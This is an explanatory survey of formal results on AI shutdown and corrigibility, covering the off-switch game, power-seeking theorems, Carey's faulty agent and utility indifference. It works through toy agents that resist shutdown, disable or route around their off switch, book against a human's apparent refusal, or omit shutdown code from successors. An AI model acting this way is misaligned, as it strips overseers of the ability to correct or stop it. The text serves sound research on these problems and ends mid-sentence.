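# Existence Proofs of Safe AI Behavior and the Symmetry Argument

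## What is an existence proof of safe behavior, and what is the symmetry argument?

An existence proof of safe behavior, or safety result, is a mathematical proof that at least one agent in a precisely stated model behaves safely. The agent might defer to people (for instance, by letting them decide whether to switch it off), keep its side effects small or cause only bounded harm. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective, and the agents in these proofs are far simpler than any AI system in use. AI safety researchers have also proved failure results, which are proofs that some, most or all agents of a given kind resist shutdown, seek power or cause catastrophe.

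The symmetry argument is that theorems about AI failure and theorems about AI safety deserve comparable weight as evidence about real AI systems, because both come from toy models. By this argument, anyone who dismisses the safety results as unrealistic should dismiss the failure results for the same reason.

Much of the literature is about the off switch. Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 radio address that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Some later commentators saw no reason why a machine would resist being turned off unless somebody had programmed it to preserve itself. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that no such programming is necessary, because a machine cannot achieve its goals while it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) recounts this exchange and builds a formal model to examine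 it, since both sides had relied largely on informal arguments.

### The idealized agent

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that serve the objective better. When an idealized agent is unsure what an action will lead to, it calculates the action's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the products. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility. Words like "prefers" and "wants", when applied to such an agent, are shorthand for comparisons between these numbers.

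Suppose a software agent has drawn up a new delivery schedule for a company. The schedule has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the company and a 20% chance of doing damage worth −20. Putting it into effect has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the agent is off, nothing happens, which is worth 0. With only these two options, the agent goes ahead. The off-switch game adds a third option, in which the agent announces its plan and waits while a human decides whether to switch it off. If the human knows whether the schedule is good, and presses the switch exactly when it is bad, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, so the agent waits.

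Longer tasks call for a model with time in it, usually a Markov decision process. The agent occupies one of a list of states, takes an action, and moves to a new state with some fixed probability. A reward function R assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and its value is the total reward the agent can expect from following it, with later rewards scaled down by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1:

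V = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …]

Here s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are the states the agent passes through. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

Real systems differ from this picture in several ways. Engineers train a large language model by adjusting billions of parameters, not by giving it a utility function, and nothing guarantees that the trained model maximizes anything. The best-known failure results come from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019), whose theorems cover only optimal policies in finite Markov decision processes. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, but they still expect their main conclusions to generalize.

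The proof alone does not support that expectation, because it shows only that the agent behaves in this way if certain assumptions hold. The theorem applies to a real system to the extent that its assumptions hold there. If they hold only approximately, someone has to show that the conclusion still holds, and sometimes it does not. Suppose the human in the delivery example presses the switch at random, with probability one half. Waiting is then worth half of 4, which is 2, and the agent does better to disable the switch and go ahead.

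Subtler changes can also make the agent stop deferring. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the human and the agent different private information. In one example, only the human knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the agent knows which version its file-deleting code is compatible with. Under some observations, the agent's best policy is not to consult the human, even though the human is perfectly rational. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) also questions the assumptions that the agent values learning at all and that it is certain to learn what people actually prefer.

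### Four claims about one switch

Statements about agents and off switches often sound alike and differ greatly in strength. Four of them need separate names.

(Some) At least one agent in the model leaves its off switch alone and lets the human decide.

(Every) Every agent in the model that meets condition C interferes with its off switch.

(Most) Most of the objectives an agent in the model could have make interference optimal.

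(Trained) The systems that developers will actually train interfere with their off switches.

The delivery agent's behavior with a well-informed human proves Some, the claim that at least one agent does not interfere. This existence proof is very small but complete. The same agent's behavior with someone who presses the button at random proves that at least one agent does interfere, so failure results can be existence proofs too.

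In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves a theorem of the form of Every: an agent that meets a few conditions, each of which looks harmless, will in many cases interfere with its shutdown button, either to stop people from pressing it or to get it pressed, even when it has to give something up to do so. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) counts six conditions behind Thornley's first theorem. One is transitivity: an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Another is that the agent does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows. An agent that meets all six reliably acts to keep the button unpressed if it expects to do better that way, and presses the button if it expects to do worse. Every and Some can both be true. In that case, the agent that defers does not meet C, so a designer who wants a deferring agent has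 to give up some part of C. Thornley recommends using the theorems in this way, to guide the search for solutions.

A claim about "most" agents has a different structure because it involves counting. Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any one of four states, one of which is being off, and only the reward of the final state matters. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the states in 24 ways, and the off state gets the 4 in six of them. In the other 18, the optimal policy avoids shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove general theorems of this kind, in which most ways of reshuffling the rewards among states favor keeping options open. They use "most" in a technical sense, meaning that for any starting reward function, at least as many of its reshufflings favor the behavior as disfavor it, so an even split qualifies. Such a claim is compatible with the existence of compliant agents,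 since shutdown is optimal in six of the 24 cases above.

None of the three claims about the model yields Trained without a further premise, and the premise is different in each case.

- Every needs the premise that the system in question meets C. If that is uncertain, the probability that the system interferes is at least as high as the probability that it meets C.
- Most needs a premise about how training selects objectives. If training were equally likely to produce any of the 24 reward assignments, the chance of an agent that avoids shutdown would be three in four. If developers reliably landed among the other six, it would be zero.
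- Some, used to predict that trained systems will defer, needs the premise that developers can find the deferring agent, build it and recognize that they have done so.

Trained also doesn't imply Every or Most. It could be true because of a quirk in current training methods even if Every and Most were both false.

Turner and colleagues themselves acknowledge the gap between Most and Trained. Their count gives every reshuffling the same weight, but they note that some may be more likely in practice because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that designers may still find it hard to specify one without bad incentives. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes the objection much more forcefully. An agent maximizes the values it has, so we can learn little about its behavior from facts about reshuffled versions of those values. Thorstad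 also separates the claim that power would help agents reach many different goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. For example, money would help most people with most of their goals, but few people rob banks to get it.

Thorstad's Dreamland case shows how much the count depends on how the modeler divides the world into states. It replaces the single off state with a network of seven harmless states, which the agent can move among freely but never leave. Ten different rewards are distributed among these seven states and the three original alternatives. The highest reward falls inside the network in seven tenths of the arrangements, so "most" objectives favor going in and staying there. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the seven states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with that reply, but notes that it abandons the counting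 on which the original result depends.

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried in 2023 to supply the missing premise about training. On Thorstad's reading, they assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to optimal behavior in the situations it met during training, and they conclude that it is likely to avoid shutdown in certain new situations. Thorstad rejects the assumption because much of what current models learn in familiar situations carries over to unfamiliar ones. *The Veto Variable* (2026) takes the power-seeking theorems as support, but says that how trained frontier systems represent shutdown internally remains an open empirical question.

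### What an existence proof rules out

An existence proof is most useful against a claim of impossibility. Schlimm (2008), in *Learning from the existence of models*, uses four cases from the history of psychology to illustrate how the mere existence of a working model can make a hypothesis viable after people had ruled it out a priori. Similarly, if someone claims that any rational agent with a goal must resist being switched off, one such agent that defers is enough to refute the claim. The proof is the same whether deferring agents are common or very rare among those the off-switch model allows, so it doesn't show how likely an agent is to defer.

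What an existence proof can refute also depends on the kind of possibility it establishes. In *Is credibility a guide to possibility?*, Sjölin Wirling examines the idea that toy models, which are very simple and highly idealized, teach us what is possible. A standard example is Thomas Schelling's checkerboard, on which two groups of counters end up segregated even though the rules allow each counter to stay in a mixed neighborhood. Philosophers commonly take the model to show that segregation is possible without a preference for it. Sjölin Wirling objects that there are several kinds of possibility, and that showing something is possible in one sense may not refute a claim that it is impossible in another. For example, showing that faster-than-light travel is possible in the broadest metaphysical sense would not rebut the claim that the laws of physics forbid it. Similarly, a proof that a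 deferring agent is mathematically possible does not refute the claim that no known training method would produce one.

Fumagalli goes further in *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models* and denies that minimal models teach us anything about the real systems they represent. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to discount both the delivery agent and the four-state agent.

### The argument in numbered form

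Researchers already use formal results to argue both sides of the practical question. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad considers the claim that it is difficult to design a competent agent that shuts down on request when its actions would otherwise lead to existential catastrophe. Thorstad notes that some formal results are used to argue against this claim, including the off-switch game, in which an agent unsure of human wishes defers to a rational human. Others are used to argue for it, including the theorems of Turner and colleagues and of Krakovna and Kramár. Thorstad does not conclude in the paper that the two groups deserve equal credence. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a work of legal scholarship on the governance of AI agents, also draws on both sides, citing Thornley's theorems and Stuart Russell's statement that machines uncertain about their objectives "will allow themselves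 to be switched off".

The symmetry argument is a proposal about how to weigh such a divided literature. It usually turns up in pieces, as a complaint about double standards or a request for consistency, and the name is only a label for the reasoning. (It has no connection with the symmetries of an environment that appear in Turner and colleagues' proofs.) Put together, the pieces come to this:

1. The weight that a theorem about a model deserves as evidence about real AI systems depends on how well the model's assumptions fit those systems, and does not depend on whether its conclusion is reassuring or alarming.
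2. The assumptions behind the main safety results fit real systems about as well, or as badly, as the assumptions behind the main failure results.
3. Therefore the main safety results and the main failure results deserve comparable weight as evidence about real AI systems.

The conclusion leaves open how much weight toy models deserve. It is consistent with giving all of them a lot of weight or, following Fumagalli, almost none. It also assumes that the claims being compared are similarly strong. "Some agent defers" and "most objectives favor resisting" differ in strength even when their assumptions are equally realistic, so a fair comparison would pair the first with "some agent resists".

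Some people reject premise 1, mostly because they think an assurance of safety must cover every case while a warning needs only one. But most of the disagreement is about premise 2. The off-switch game assumes a human who chooses roughly in line with a utility function and an agent built to serve that human. The power-seeking theorems assume an agent that finds an optimal policy, and any conclusion about how likely power-seeking is also requires an assumption about which objectives training produces. Present-day language models don't exactly match either description, and there is no agreed way to measure which mismatch is worse.

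## When will an agent unsure of our wishes let us switch it off?

The off-switch game is an assistance game, a model in which a person and an AI agent share the person's utility function, which only the person knows. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) sets out Stuart Russell's three principles behind such games: the agent's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from human behavior.

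The first principle assumes that we can get an agent to optimize a human's utility function. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which proposes a different route to agents that accept correction, objects that this is a difficult open problem. So the theorem about the off-switch game only describes what such an agent would do if someone built it.

### The game and its theorem

As in the delivery example, the agent moves first and can take its planned action at once, switch itself off, or wait for the human's decision. Acting at once includes every way of bypassing the human, such as disabling the switch. The action is worth U to the human, and having the agent off is worth 0. The human knows U, but the agent has only a probability distribution over it. The human and the agent share a utility function, so these values are also the agent's payoffs.

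A rational human lets the agent proceed when U is at least 0 and presses the switch when U is negative. Waiting therefore pays U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, which gives it an expected value of E[max(U, 0)]. The alternatives are acting at once, worth E[U], and switching off, worth 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write Δ for the advantage of waiting over the better of these two:

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

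"The Off-Switch Game" proves that Δ, the agent's incentive to let the human decide whether to switch it off, is never negative if the human is rational. Δ is strictly positive if the agent also gives some probability to U, the value of its proposed action to the human, being above 0 and some to its being below.

The proof compares waiting with each alternative separately. Waiting has a different outcome from acting at once only when U is negative, because the human then presses the switch and prevents a loss. The expected loss avoided, L, is the probability that the action is harmful times the average size of the harm. Waiting has a different outcome from switching off only when U is positive, and it then secures a gain, whose expected value is G. Δ is the smaller of L and G, neither of which can be negative. For the delivery agent described earlier, G is 0.8 × 10 = 8 and L is 0.2 × 20 =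 4, so waiting beats acting by 4. The argument works for any distribution, even if the agent is almost sure its action is good.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this reasoning exactly analogous to a theorem on the value of information. I. J. Good gave a well-known proof of the theorem in 1967. Suppose an agent maximizes expected utility, can learn something for free before it chooses, and is certain to update its beliefs by conditionalization (that is, to replace each probability with the probability given the new evidence). Such an agent never expects to do worse by learning first, because it can still make the choice it would have made anyway. In the off-switch game, the agent learns for free from the human's decision whether U is positive or negative.

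The agent gains from waiting only if the human's decision depends on U, which is why the delivery agent did better to bypass someone who pressed the switch at random. The agent must also be uncertain about U. Otherwise it has nothing to learn from the human's decision, and any chance of a human mistake makes waiting the worse option.

### Rob and the hotel

Russell illustrates the theorem with an example that Neth retells and extends. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking has an expected utility of 10. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the bookings she would approve are worth 30 on average. Asking therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 30 = 18, so Rob asks.

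Now suppose Rob is more confident and expects a value between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40, while asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob still asks, as the theorem requires, but the advantage of asking has shrunk from 8 to 0.5.

The advantage is so small that a slight chance of error can change Rob's decision. Neth supposes that Alice's answer is misleading with some small probability e, so that a yes comes through as a no, or a no as a yes. Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. Neth works out the consequences for the confident Rob. The first row below applies the same calculation to the less confident Rob as an illustration.

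| Rob's belief about the booking | Book at once | Ask, with no errors | Ask, with error rate e | Asking stops paying at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 18 − 26e | about 31% |
| Anywhere from −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 40.5 − 41e | about 1.2% |

In the first row, a wanted booking goes through with probability 1 − e, so the expected gain is 18(1 − e). An unwanted one goes through with probability e, for an expected loss of 0.4 × 20 × e = 8e. In general, if acting beats switching off, the agent does better to act without asking once e exceeds L/(G + L). An agent that expects less harm from its action will therefore stop asking at a lower rate of human error.

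Neth uses the example to separate hearing Alice's answer from being bound by it, which Good's theorem seems to join. At an error rate of 2%, the confident Rob does worse by deferring (39.68) than by booking at once (40). Rob loses utility by being bound by the answer, but still satisfies every assumption of Good's theorem and loses nothing by hearing it. If Alice seems to say no, Rob should conclude that there is still about a 16% chance that she wants the hotel. A wanted booking gains 45 on average and an unwanted one loses only 5, so booking against her apparent wishes has an expected value of nearly 3, and Rob would book even after hearing a no.

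### When people make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows well enough what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

To analyze such cases, they suppose that the human lets an action of value U proceed with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the base of natural logarithms. A larger β means a more erratic human, and mistakes are most common when little is at stake. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, derive the exact point at which deference ends if the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The agent defers if and only if

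|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

Suppose Rob's belief has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 30. Rob then defers as long as β is at most 11.25. At that level, Alice wrongly turns down a hotel worth 10 about 29% of the time and one worth 40 about 3% of the time. If Rob's standard deviation falls to 15, the variance falls to a quarter of what it was, and so does the limit on β, to about 2.8. Alice must then be more reliable for Rob to keep deferring.

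*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops the assumptions about the shape of the agent's belief and of the human's errors. Because game theory deals with rational players, the paper models a human who errs 10% of the time as a rational player whose utility function has a 10% chance of being the negative of the real one. The agent's best choice then depends on only five quantities: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the human's reliability in each case. Applied to the hotel, the proof gives the same 18 − 26e as above.

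Of Alice's two kinds of mistake, only rejecting hotels she would like gives Rob a reason to bypass her. If she sometimes approves hotels she will dislike but never rejects one she would like, asking her is still at least as good as booking at once, since at worst she approves every hotel, and Rob would have booked them all anyway. For the confident Rob, wrongly losing just 1.3% of the good bookings outweighs the benefit of avoiding all the bad ones.

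Benavoli and colleagues find it unrealistic to model a human as someone who sometimes minimizes their own utility, so they instead model people as having trouble telling apart options of similar value. They prove that an agent remains under such a person's supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what the person wants, though this doesn't guarantee that it will. They also trace some apparent irrationality to the way developers collect preferences. Someone forced to choose between two answers they cannot compare may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and the agent will treat the inconsistency as an error. To address this, they propose letting people decline to choose.

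Proponents reply to all of these cases that an assistant should sometimes overrule a person who is making a mistake. Few people would want the car to obey the toddler. Neth grants that Rob acts rationally given its beliefs, but points out that this is reassuring only if its initial beliefs are sensible. The off-switch game was appealing because designers would not have to specify human preferences correctly, since the agent would defer when it was wrong. If people's answers can mislead the agent, its deference depends on its prior (the beliefs it starts with), and a correct prior is presumably as hard to specify as a correct reward function. Neth borrows another case from Russell, in which a plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. If Rob were confident enough in this plan, it would carry it out without asking.

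Designers could strengthen the agent's incentive to wait by making it less confident, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that too much uncertainty makes it less useful. They model a designer programming an agent for a customer whose preferences the agent can observe only roughly. The agent produces the most value when it is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants. Uncertainty beyond that reduces its value, and the loss grows more steeply when the agent has more actions to choose from.

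### When the programmers make a mistake

The agents so far have had accurate values or reasonable doubts about them. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines what happens when there is a bug in the agent's reward function. (CIRL, short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an older name for assistance games.)

In Carey's example, the agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one. The risky action is worth 2 half the time and −50 the other half, and only the human knows which. The human recommends an action, and the agent decides whether to follow the advice. One time in ten, the agent has a sign error in its reward function, which turns the −50 into +54. The faulty agent does not know about the error and values the risky action at either 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the human recommends.

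The faulty agent meets the harmful case in 5% of games, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Even with perfect advice, the other games add at most 1.45 to the average, so the human would be better off not playing. Carey then changes the game step by step.

1. The human gets an off switch. After the agent has started on the risky course, the human can tell it to shut down, for a payoff of 0, but the agent decides whether to comply. The faulty agent expects at least 2 from continuing, so it ignores the order.
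2. The programmers hard-code the agent to shut down on command. The human can now recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the agent starts on the risky course anyway. Working agents earn 1 and faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9.
3. The agent discovers a way around the switch, a path to the same risky outcome on which nobody can order a shutdown. The faulty agent expects people to give a wrong order now and then, so it takes this path, and the loss of 50 returns.

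Carey also tries two fixes for the third game. A large reward for shutting down makes even the working agents shut down, so they achieve nothing. Utility indifference, which compensates the agent for whatever it would lose by shutting down, fails if getting around the switch earns the agent even 0.01.

None of this contradicts the theorem. The faulty agent gives zero probability to the risky action being harmful, so L is 0 in the rule above, and the slightest chance of human error ends its deference. It interprets a shutdown order as a human error. More evidence does not help, because the truth is not among the possibilities the agent considers. Carey adds that a mistaken prior or a bad discount rate could cause similar trouble. Carey thinks a shutdown button is for occasions when everything else has failed, so it should not depend on the rest of the system being free of critical errors.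 Carey would prefer a small module, simple enough to verify rigorously, that can override the agent and that the agent has no incentive to remove.

Adam Gleave replied to this criticism in a comment on Freedman and Gleave (2022), *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*. ("Corrigible" agents cooperate with attempts to correct them or shut them down.) Gleave calls misspecification a real problem but notes that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly. As far as Gleave knows, the inventors of the framework never believed it solved the problem under Carey's assumptions. This is a fair defense of the inventors, but it is less convincing as a defense of the theorem's relevance, because some methods tolerate mistakes that others do not. In the second game, the hard-coded switch limits the damage from a sign error, while the deferring agent acts on the error. Carey still thinks it quite feasible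 to describe an agent with a suitable override module within the framework.

### Agents that would rather not know

Good's theorem requires an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update by conditionalization. Neth doubts that AI agents will meet either condition.

Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes. An agent that follows one of them can prefer to avoid free information, because the information might mislead it into abandoning a good choice. Agents can also avoid free information under theories that let them hold a range of probabilities where the evidence does not justify a single number. Neth considers it reasonable to reply that designers should not build such agents, but sees a drawback, since many people are themselves sensitive to risk and ambiguity and may want their assistants to be the same.

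The second condition is harder to satisfy by design. Exact conditionalization is computationally intractable in general, so a real agent can at best approximate it. A sufficiently advanced agent would also recognize that it is a physical system whose updating might go wrong. If it gives this any probability, there will be some situation where refusing free information maximizes its expected utility.

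A proponent can answer that such situations may be very rare. Neth responds that a single failure to defer could be irreversible, and that there is no good reason to think failures will be extremely unlikely. The second response is strong for misleading answers, since people often misreport what they want, and an error rate of just over 1% is enough to keep a confident agent from deferring. It is weaker for agents that doubt their own updating, because Neth's existence proof shows that such an agent refuses to learn in some situation but does not show how often a real agent would encounter one.

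Neth also grants, for the sake of argument, that AI agents can sensibly be described as following decision rules. So the doubt about whether trained models maximize anything applies to Neth's objections as much as to the theorem they target.

### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, whose authors include Russell, one of the inventors of the original game, removes this assumption. Its main example, the file-deleting agent mentioned earlier, has these payoffs for running the code, with all four combinations equally likely:

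| Operating system (only the human knows) | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

The agent can see which kind of code it has. If it always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does best if the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Legacy code can do little damage, and the human knows that any code the agent asks about is modern.

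If the human knows everything relevant that the agent has observed, or the agent can communicate all of it, there is an optimal arrangement in which the agent always asks, even if neither of them knows the full state of the world. Short of that, giving the human more information can make the agent ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the agent always asks a human who sees only the first digit of the version number. If the human sees the whole number, the best policy is for the agent to ask about only one of the two types of code. This raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3 but gives the human less control. Letting the agent send a slightly more detailed message can have the same effect.

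The paper argues that a policy that maximizes the payoff function in such a model can be undesirable, because that function may not capture everything the human cares about. The paper offers this as a reply to the defense that the agent acts alone only when doing so serves the human better. It does not establish how often its examples would arise naturally.

Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, responds by changing what the agent values. The agent has five separate objectives, including deference and keeping the switch accessible, weighted so that task performance can never outweigh deference. Nayebi proves that this agent defers in a single round of an adapted version of the partially observable game. The proof restores deference under private information, but the deference now comes from the weighted objectives rather than from uncertainty about human wishes.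 It therefore supports the claim that a deferring agent is possible, but not the original explanation of why an agent would defer.

### Longer games and settled goals

The original game also lasts a single round, and the agent loses nothing by asking. Freedman and Gleave relax both assumptions. In a game of 100 rounds, the agent might propose a harmful action in the first round, and the human might tell it to shut down. The agent correctly infers that the action was bad, but it stays on because it might find a better one in the remaining 99 rounds. Giving the human a third answer, "wait", fixes this. The human can say "wait" if they have another useful task in mind, so the agent can take a shutdown order to mean that there is none.

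Long plans are also harder to evaluate than single actions, so humans are more likely to misjudge them. The agent can ask about one small step at a time, but then it asks constantly, and a household robot that requested permission before picking up each mug would be almost useless. When questions burden the human, the best policy is to act on some uncertain judgments without asking.

Freedman and Gleave conclude that small, well-justified changes can break the result, and they warn against assuming that proofs of this kind will hold for real systems. They also observe that their agents' failures are fairly mild. After the human rejects a proposal, the agents typically pause, seek more information or choose a cautious action, and are unlikely to carry out the rejected plan. Gleave would rather have an assistant that asks only when it is really unsure than one that is strictly corrigible, provided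 its uncertainty is well calibrated. Carey's faulty agent lacks that calibration and carries out the rejected plan.

Agents that would each defer on their own may not defer as a group. Agrawal and colleagues prove that two such agents do defer together if the value of their combined actions is the sum of the actions' separate values. For several other ways of combining the values, they find cases in which the agents do not defer.

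The agent also learns over time. The less confident Rob tolerates an error rate of 31%, but after enough bookings it may come to resemble the confident version, which tolerates 1.2%. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others call this the problem of fully updated deference, because an agent that has learned all it can may have no uncertainty left to make it defer. Gleave replies that this may be acceptable if the agent has learned a person's preferences perfectly, but that a misspecified agent could become just as certain of something false. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. If the agent can learn about human preferences from other sources, it may do best to disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

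*The Veto Variable* goes further and conjectures that real systems usually act on goals they treat as settled. If so, the theorem's condition of uncertainty would seldom hold. The paper acknowledges serious rivals to this conjecture. One is AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's view that training that rewards deference and penalizes avoiding shutdown could make corrigibility stable. An agent trained this way might defer without being uncertain about human wishes.

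## Can an agent be made indifferent to being switched off?

Utility indifference is a method for removing an agent's incentive to resist shutdown by adding to its utility whatever it would lose by shutting down. Unlike the agent in the off-switch game, an indifferent agent doesn't need to learn from the human's decision and can be completely certain of its goal. It doesn't interfere with the button because it expects the same utility whether or not people press it, even if they press it at random.

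### A compensation of 8

Suppose an agent expects a utility of 10 if it keeps running and 2 if it shuts down, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press its shutdown button. If it leaves the button alone, its expected utility is 6. If blocking the button lowers its utility by 1, blocking gives it 9, so it blocks the button. It would still do so for any reduction less than 4, or less than 8 if a press were certain.

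Now the designers add 8 to the agent's utility whenever it shuts down after a press. Shutting down is then worth 2 + 8 = 10, the same as running, so the agent expects 10 whatever the probability of a press. Blocking the button would still leave it with 9, so it no longer blocks it. The compensation has to be exact. If it were 5, the agent would still give up some utility to block the button. If it were 12, shutting down would be worth 14, and the agent would give up some utility to get the button pressed.

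The compensation also leaves the agent with no motive to keep the button working. If the button breaks, the agent expects 10 with or without a repair, so it will not give up even 0.01 to fix it.

The method goes back to *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), where it was meant to protect another safeguard. The paper describes an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a person ready to blow it up at the first sign of defection. The AI could seize the detonator before defecting. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as defecting successfully, it would probably not bother, since seizing the detonator would make its plan more complicated and more likely to fail.

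Setting the two values equal by hand would require knowing how much the AI values defection. Armstrong instead calculates a correction from the AI's own utility function. Let X be a random event, such as a quantum measurement, that sets off the explosives if it comes out as 1 and leaves them alone if it comes out as 0. For any given history up to that point, let U₁ be the AI's average utility over the worlds where X = 1, and U₀ its average over the worlds where X = 0. In the worlds where X = 1, the designers replace the utility u with

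v = u − U₁ + U₀

With the numbers above, an outcome worth 2 becomes worth 2 − 2 + 10 = 10. Armstrong proves that an agent maximizing v makes the same decisions before X regardless of the probability that X = 1. The designers must be able to edit the utility function but don't need to understand it.

### Five requirements

Armstrong was also one of the authors of the paper that made shutdown a standard test problem, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. They describe a corrigible agent as one that tolerates or assists correction, does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new systems. For an agent with a shutdown button, they turn this into five requirements:

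1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
4. It builds other agents, including its own successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Their model has three steps. The agent takes an action a, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. It has a normal utility function U_N and a shutdown utility function U_S, which rewards shutting down. The combined utility function is

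U = U_N, if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a), if somebody does

and the compensating term is

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

After the agent takes action a, f(a) is what it would expect from running minus what it expects from shutting down. In the example, f(a) is 10 − 2 = 8.

After a press, the agent's expected utility is E[U_S | press; a] + f(a). Substituting the formula for f(a) cancels the U_S terms and leaves E[U_N | no press; a], which is also its expected utility if nobody presses the button. This holds for every action, so the probability of a press doesn't affect the agent's expected utility. Suppose the agent gives up 1 unit of utility for a way of blocking the button that only sometimes works. Running is now worth 9 and the compensation f(a) falls to 7, so the agent gets 9 with or without a press, instead of the 10 it would get by leaving the button alone.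 Once the button is pressed, f(a) is fixed, and the agent can do better only by scoring well on U_S, which means shutting down.

A constant bonus would not work for long. If the agent won a lottery and then expected 30 from continuing to run, a bonus of 8 would leave shutdown worth 20 less than running, and the agent would again have a motive to block the button. In longer tasks, the designers therefore need a separate bonus for every possible history.

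### What the agent has no reason to protect

Soares and colleagues prove that, until someone presses the button, their agent behaves exactly like an agent that pursues U_N and is certain that nobody will ever press it. An agent with that belief has no use for a shutdown mechanism. If it were writing control software for construction machinery, and code that stops the machines on command took slightly longer to write, it would leave that code out.

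| | With shutdown code | Without shutdown code |
|---|---|---|
| U_N if nobody presses the button | 9.9 | 10 |
| U_S after a press | 2 | −1,000 |
| Compensation | 7.9 | 1,010 |
| Total after a press | 9.9 | 10 |

The agent leaves the code out to gain 0.1, even though the machines will then keep running after a shutdown command. Soares and colleagues prove that it makes this choice however small the gain and however large the harm, because greater harm brings greater compensation. *Utility indifference*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, credits Yudkowsky and Fallenstein with a similar argument against Armstrong's original version and draws the lesson "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function".

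The requirement about successors therefore conflicts with the requirement to pursue the normal goal otherwise, because an agent that uses any resources to preserve its shutdown behavior is no longer doing exactly what a U_N maximizer would do. Telling the agent to preserve that behavior no matter how many resources it takes would not help either, since it might use enormous amounts checking repeatedly that it could still shut down. Nayebi's layered objectives handle the conflict by ranking a working switch above the task.

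The agent also has no reason to protect the compensation. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a robot that gives wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. If it maximizes both rewards, it gives everybody a wristband so that it can sell more drinks, which earns it a reward of 0.99 per person. Giving wristbands only to people who look old enough would earn about 0.50. A compensating reward, added when the robot changes jobs, cancels the gain from the extra wristbands, so the robot goes back to judging people by their apparent age. But an agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting this compensation. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a slight change to the formula to make it more stable.

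Since an indifferent agent has no preference about the button, any small advantage can decide what it does. In Carey's example, an extra 0.01 was enough to make the agent bypass its switch. An agent with the 2015 utility function would never sacrifice anything to avoid a press, but it would disable the button if the most efficient way of doing its job happened to involve that.

### Strange bets

Because the agent acts as though nobody will press the button, it can also make a good outcome look certain by arranging for the button to be pressed after a bad one. Soares and colleagues give the example of a coin toss worth 10 to the agent on heads and 0 on tails. If the agent just watches the coin, the toss is worth 5 on average. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, no press would mean the coin had landed heads, so E[U_N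 | no press; a] is 10 and the agent builds the arm.

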